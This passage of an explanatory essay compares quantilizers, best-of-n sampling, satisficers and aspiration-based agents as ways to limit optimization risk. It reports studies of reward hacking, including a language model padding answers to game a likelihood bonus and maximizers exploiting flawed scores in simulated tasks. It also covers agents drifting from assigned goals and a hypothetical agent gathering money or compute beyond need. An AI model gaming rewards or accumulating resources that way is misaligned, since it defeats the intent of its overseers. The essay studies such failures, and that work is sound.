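An agent could instead quantilize over whole ten-step plans, which limits the increase in risk to a factor of ten if q stays at 0.1. But if only one option in ten is useful at each step, only one plan in 10¹⁰ has only useful steps, so q has to be about 10⁻¹⁰. Self-improvement can also compound the risk. If each AI system quantilizes with q = 0.1 and its successor treats that system's choices as the trusted distribution, five generations can raise the risk by a factor of 100,000.

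### Best-of-n and the first acceptable draw

Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee, although it always returns the highest-scoring of its n candidates. An action can be returned only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-100 can therefore make an action at most 100 times as likely, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

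The quantilizer picks slightly better actions on average under this limit on risk. Its average pick is better than 99.5% of trusted actions, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, which never happens with the quantilizer. A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 candidates and choosing at random among the ten with the highest scores. This also makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

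A satisficer can have this protection too, if it draws candidates at random from a trusted distribution and accepts the first one that passes. It then chooses actions with the same probabilities as a quantilizer whose q equals the share of candidates that pass. If one in 100 passes, it needs 100 draws on average, and no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The risk can therefore grow by at most a factor equal to the average number of draws. An agent that typically needs a billion draws to find something acceptable has no useful guarantee, even if its standard sounds modest.

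### When imitation is safer

Taylor's guarantee assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. Carey extended the analysis to hidden effects that can also be good. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the harmful half has higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those actions and causes a hidden harm of 100 every time.

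A weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known limit. If benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the person guarantees a minimum performance. If only benefits are unlimited, either exact imitation or full maximization gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. Quantilizing is therefore the best choice in theory only when a person's actions may be much worse than they look but not much better.

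Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the maximizing system parked it on a hill instead of driving it to the finish. Another rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the system made it fall over. The third task was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this as cheating.

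The quantilizers did better than the maximizing systems on all three tasks, but better than plain imitation only with the robot. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, although the abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Pinball, one of those two, was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from recorded games, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four. With so few examples to copy, a system may play badly even if every example is good.

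### Aiming for a range

Another group of designs replaces the one-sided threshold with a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a research project with Jobst Heitzig, describes an agent that has to bring the expected totals of several measurements into a given set, called the aspiration set. A shopper's set might contain every mix of ten oranges and apples that costs at most €1 per item. The agent doesn't try to maximize any of the measurements and never combines them into a single score.

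At each step, the agent works out which expected totals each action could still lead to. It picks one action freely, adds others that can offset it, and then chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the overall expected total within the target set. Suppose it needs an expected total of 5. The first action it picks can lead to anything from 6 to 9, and another can lead to anything from 2 to 4. It can flip a coin to choose between them, then aim for 6 if it takes the first or 4 if it takes the second. It then repeats the process with its new target.

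A target of at least ten paperclips allows a plan that would make a million for certain. A range of 9 to 11 excludes that plan, but the range applies to the average number made, so it still allows a plan with a one-in-100,000 chance of making a million. It also allows the agent to take over a steelworks to make exactly ten.

Dima and colleagues therefore favor safer actions among those the range allows. One of their criteria measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another measures how far its behavior departs from a default, such as what people usually do. They advise against minimizing these measures outright, since that would bring back the problems of extreme optimization. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with safer actions more likely.

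The design lets a user set a maximum probability in the aspiration set for any harm they can name, and the agent will stay within that limit if its model of the world is accurate. A quantilizer doesn't need a list of harms, but it does need a trusted source that seldom causes them.

The aspiration-based method is hard to use in vast action spaces because its computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions. That is manageable for a few thousand actions but impossible for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. The agent could consider a short list of proposals instead, but its safety would then depend on where the proposals come from. The method also assumes a finite, fully known environment in which no situation occurs twice. Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with learned estimates are promising for a single measurement.

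The program may also contain a maximizer. With one measurement, the agent can find the range of possible totals by working out how to get the lowest and the highest. Someone who wanted a maximizer could keep the plan for the highest total and discard the rest.

### Satisficing in language models

Recent work on language models uses the word "satisficing" for systems that still maximize something. SITAlign, a method described in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold on average. At each step it considers only a small sample of the model's own next tokens, and a penalty keeps it close to the original model. On a standard set of safety prompts, it beat the leading earlier method by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful as the comparison answers.

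The threshold for harmlessness came from an experiment with scores between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers saw no need to aim higher. But up to one in ten answers that meet the threshold may be harmful. If the most helpful answers to dangerous requests are also the most harmful, a system that picks the most helpful answer that meets the threshold will tend to select them. SITAlign's sampling and its penalty therefore do more than the threshold to keep it from choosing extreme answers.

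*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested what happens without an upper limit. A language model earned rewards for meeting requirements that a program could check. It earned a bonus if the likelihood of its answer, a rough sign of natural writing, fell within a set range.

| Condition for the bonus | Change in requirements met | Change in quality |
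|---|---|---|
| No lower limit on likelihood | +20.78 | −1.82 |
| No upper limit on likelihood | +8.45 | −0.47 |

Unlike the other two versions, the full band improved both measures. Without the upper limit, the model's answers became more likely but about 60% longer, and their quality fell. This is direct evidence that a minimum standard alone can leave room for exploitation that a maximum prevents. But the system kept maximizing its total reward, so the experiment supports bounding individual signals and doesn't test a satisficing agent.

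### Do agents drift toward maximizing?

Training a system on a satisficing objective doesn't guarantee that it will satisfice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that a trained model does what its training objective rewards. Limited data and imperfect training leave a gap between the two, and designers also make mistakes in writing the objective. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how strongly it optimizes. But by the same argument, a model may learn that limit imperfectly too.

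Agents sometimes keep working after they should stop. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that go on searching a topic after finding the key information, and checking agents that reject answers that already meet the goal. The repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. In the simulated marketplace, however, agents stopped too early, usually buying from the first business that made an offer.

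An agent can also drift from its assigned goal during a long task. In the stock-trading simulations of *Technical Report* (2025), language-model agents spent some time pursuing a temporary goal that was meant to serve their main one. The longer they did so, the more they kept acting on the temporary goal afterwards, for example by failing to sell stocks that no longer suited their purpose. If the temporary goal is to gather money or computing power, such an agent might keep gathering it long after it has enough.

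These results don't show a special tendency to maximize. *Technical Report* found that agents could drift in either direction between two competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits, so any drift there was away from maximizing. Recent models mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. A developer who relies on a satisficing goal should expect it to be about as unstable as other goals and test it over long tasks and handovers between agents.

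### How much does a limited agent give up?

The loss from quantilizing, like the loss from stopping a search early, depends on how the actions' values are distributed. The table shows the average value of a quantilizer's choice when its scores are accurate and the values follow the same heavy-tailed distribution used earlier to compare stopping rules.

| q | Largest possible increase in risk | Average value, normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Average value, heavy-tailed distribution (mean 2) |
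|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 3.96 | 200 |
| 0.000001 | a million times | 4.95 | 2,000 |

With normally distributed values, reducing q from one in 100 to one in a million adds 2.3 standard deviations of value and allows 10,000 times as much risk. For routine work such as drafting letters or fixing simple bugs, that gain isn't worth the added risk. With the heavy-tailed values, the same reduction makes the choice 100 times as valuable. Research may be closer to the heavy-tailed case if a few ideas matter far more than the rest. A quantilizer that seldom makes unusual choices would then miss most of the value.

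Quantilizers compare better with maximizers when scores are unreliable, because some of a maximizer's apparent advantage is then error. They compare worse when a proof checker or similar test catches nearly every bad result and the system can't affect anything else. A maximizer can then search freely, and limiting it to humanlike proposals would give up discoveries for little extra safety.

### Would competing developers use these designs?

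Competition can make a small loss of performance matter a lot. Suppose two companies draw designs whose quality follows the same normal distribution, and every customer buys the better product. One company sells the best of 1,000 designs, and the other picks at random from the top 1%. The first company's product is better by only about 0.6 standard deviations on average, but it wins the whole market about 90% of the time. In a market where customers accept any adequate product, the second company would lose little.

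Competition also gives developers a reason to limit optimization when too much of it visibly harms their products. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model during training is one such limit. But a company trying to maximize sales would set these limits where customers notice a decline, which may be far beyond the point where rare disasters become too likely. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs.

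Companies may find it easier to adopt limited designs for parts of a system. Dima and colleagues note that a planner that maximizes an overall goal can still give its components bounded tasks, such as buying a fixed number of parts. Each component then has no reason to do more than its task requires. But the planner is still a maximizer, and it could assign thousands of modest tasks that together have an extreme effect.

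Whether a developer accepts a tighter limit also depends on how much of a disaster's cost it would have to pay. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and a q of 0.01 raises its probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 per decision. A developer that had to pay in full would need to gain at least $990,000 from each decision to justify the added risk. A developer that would go bankrupt after losing $100 million can lose no more than that, so a gain of $9,900 would be enough.
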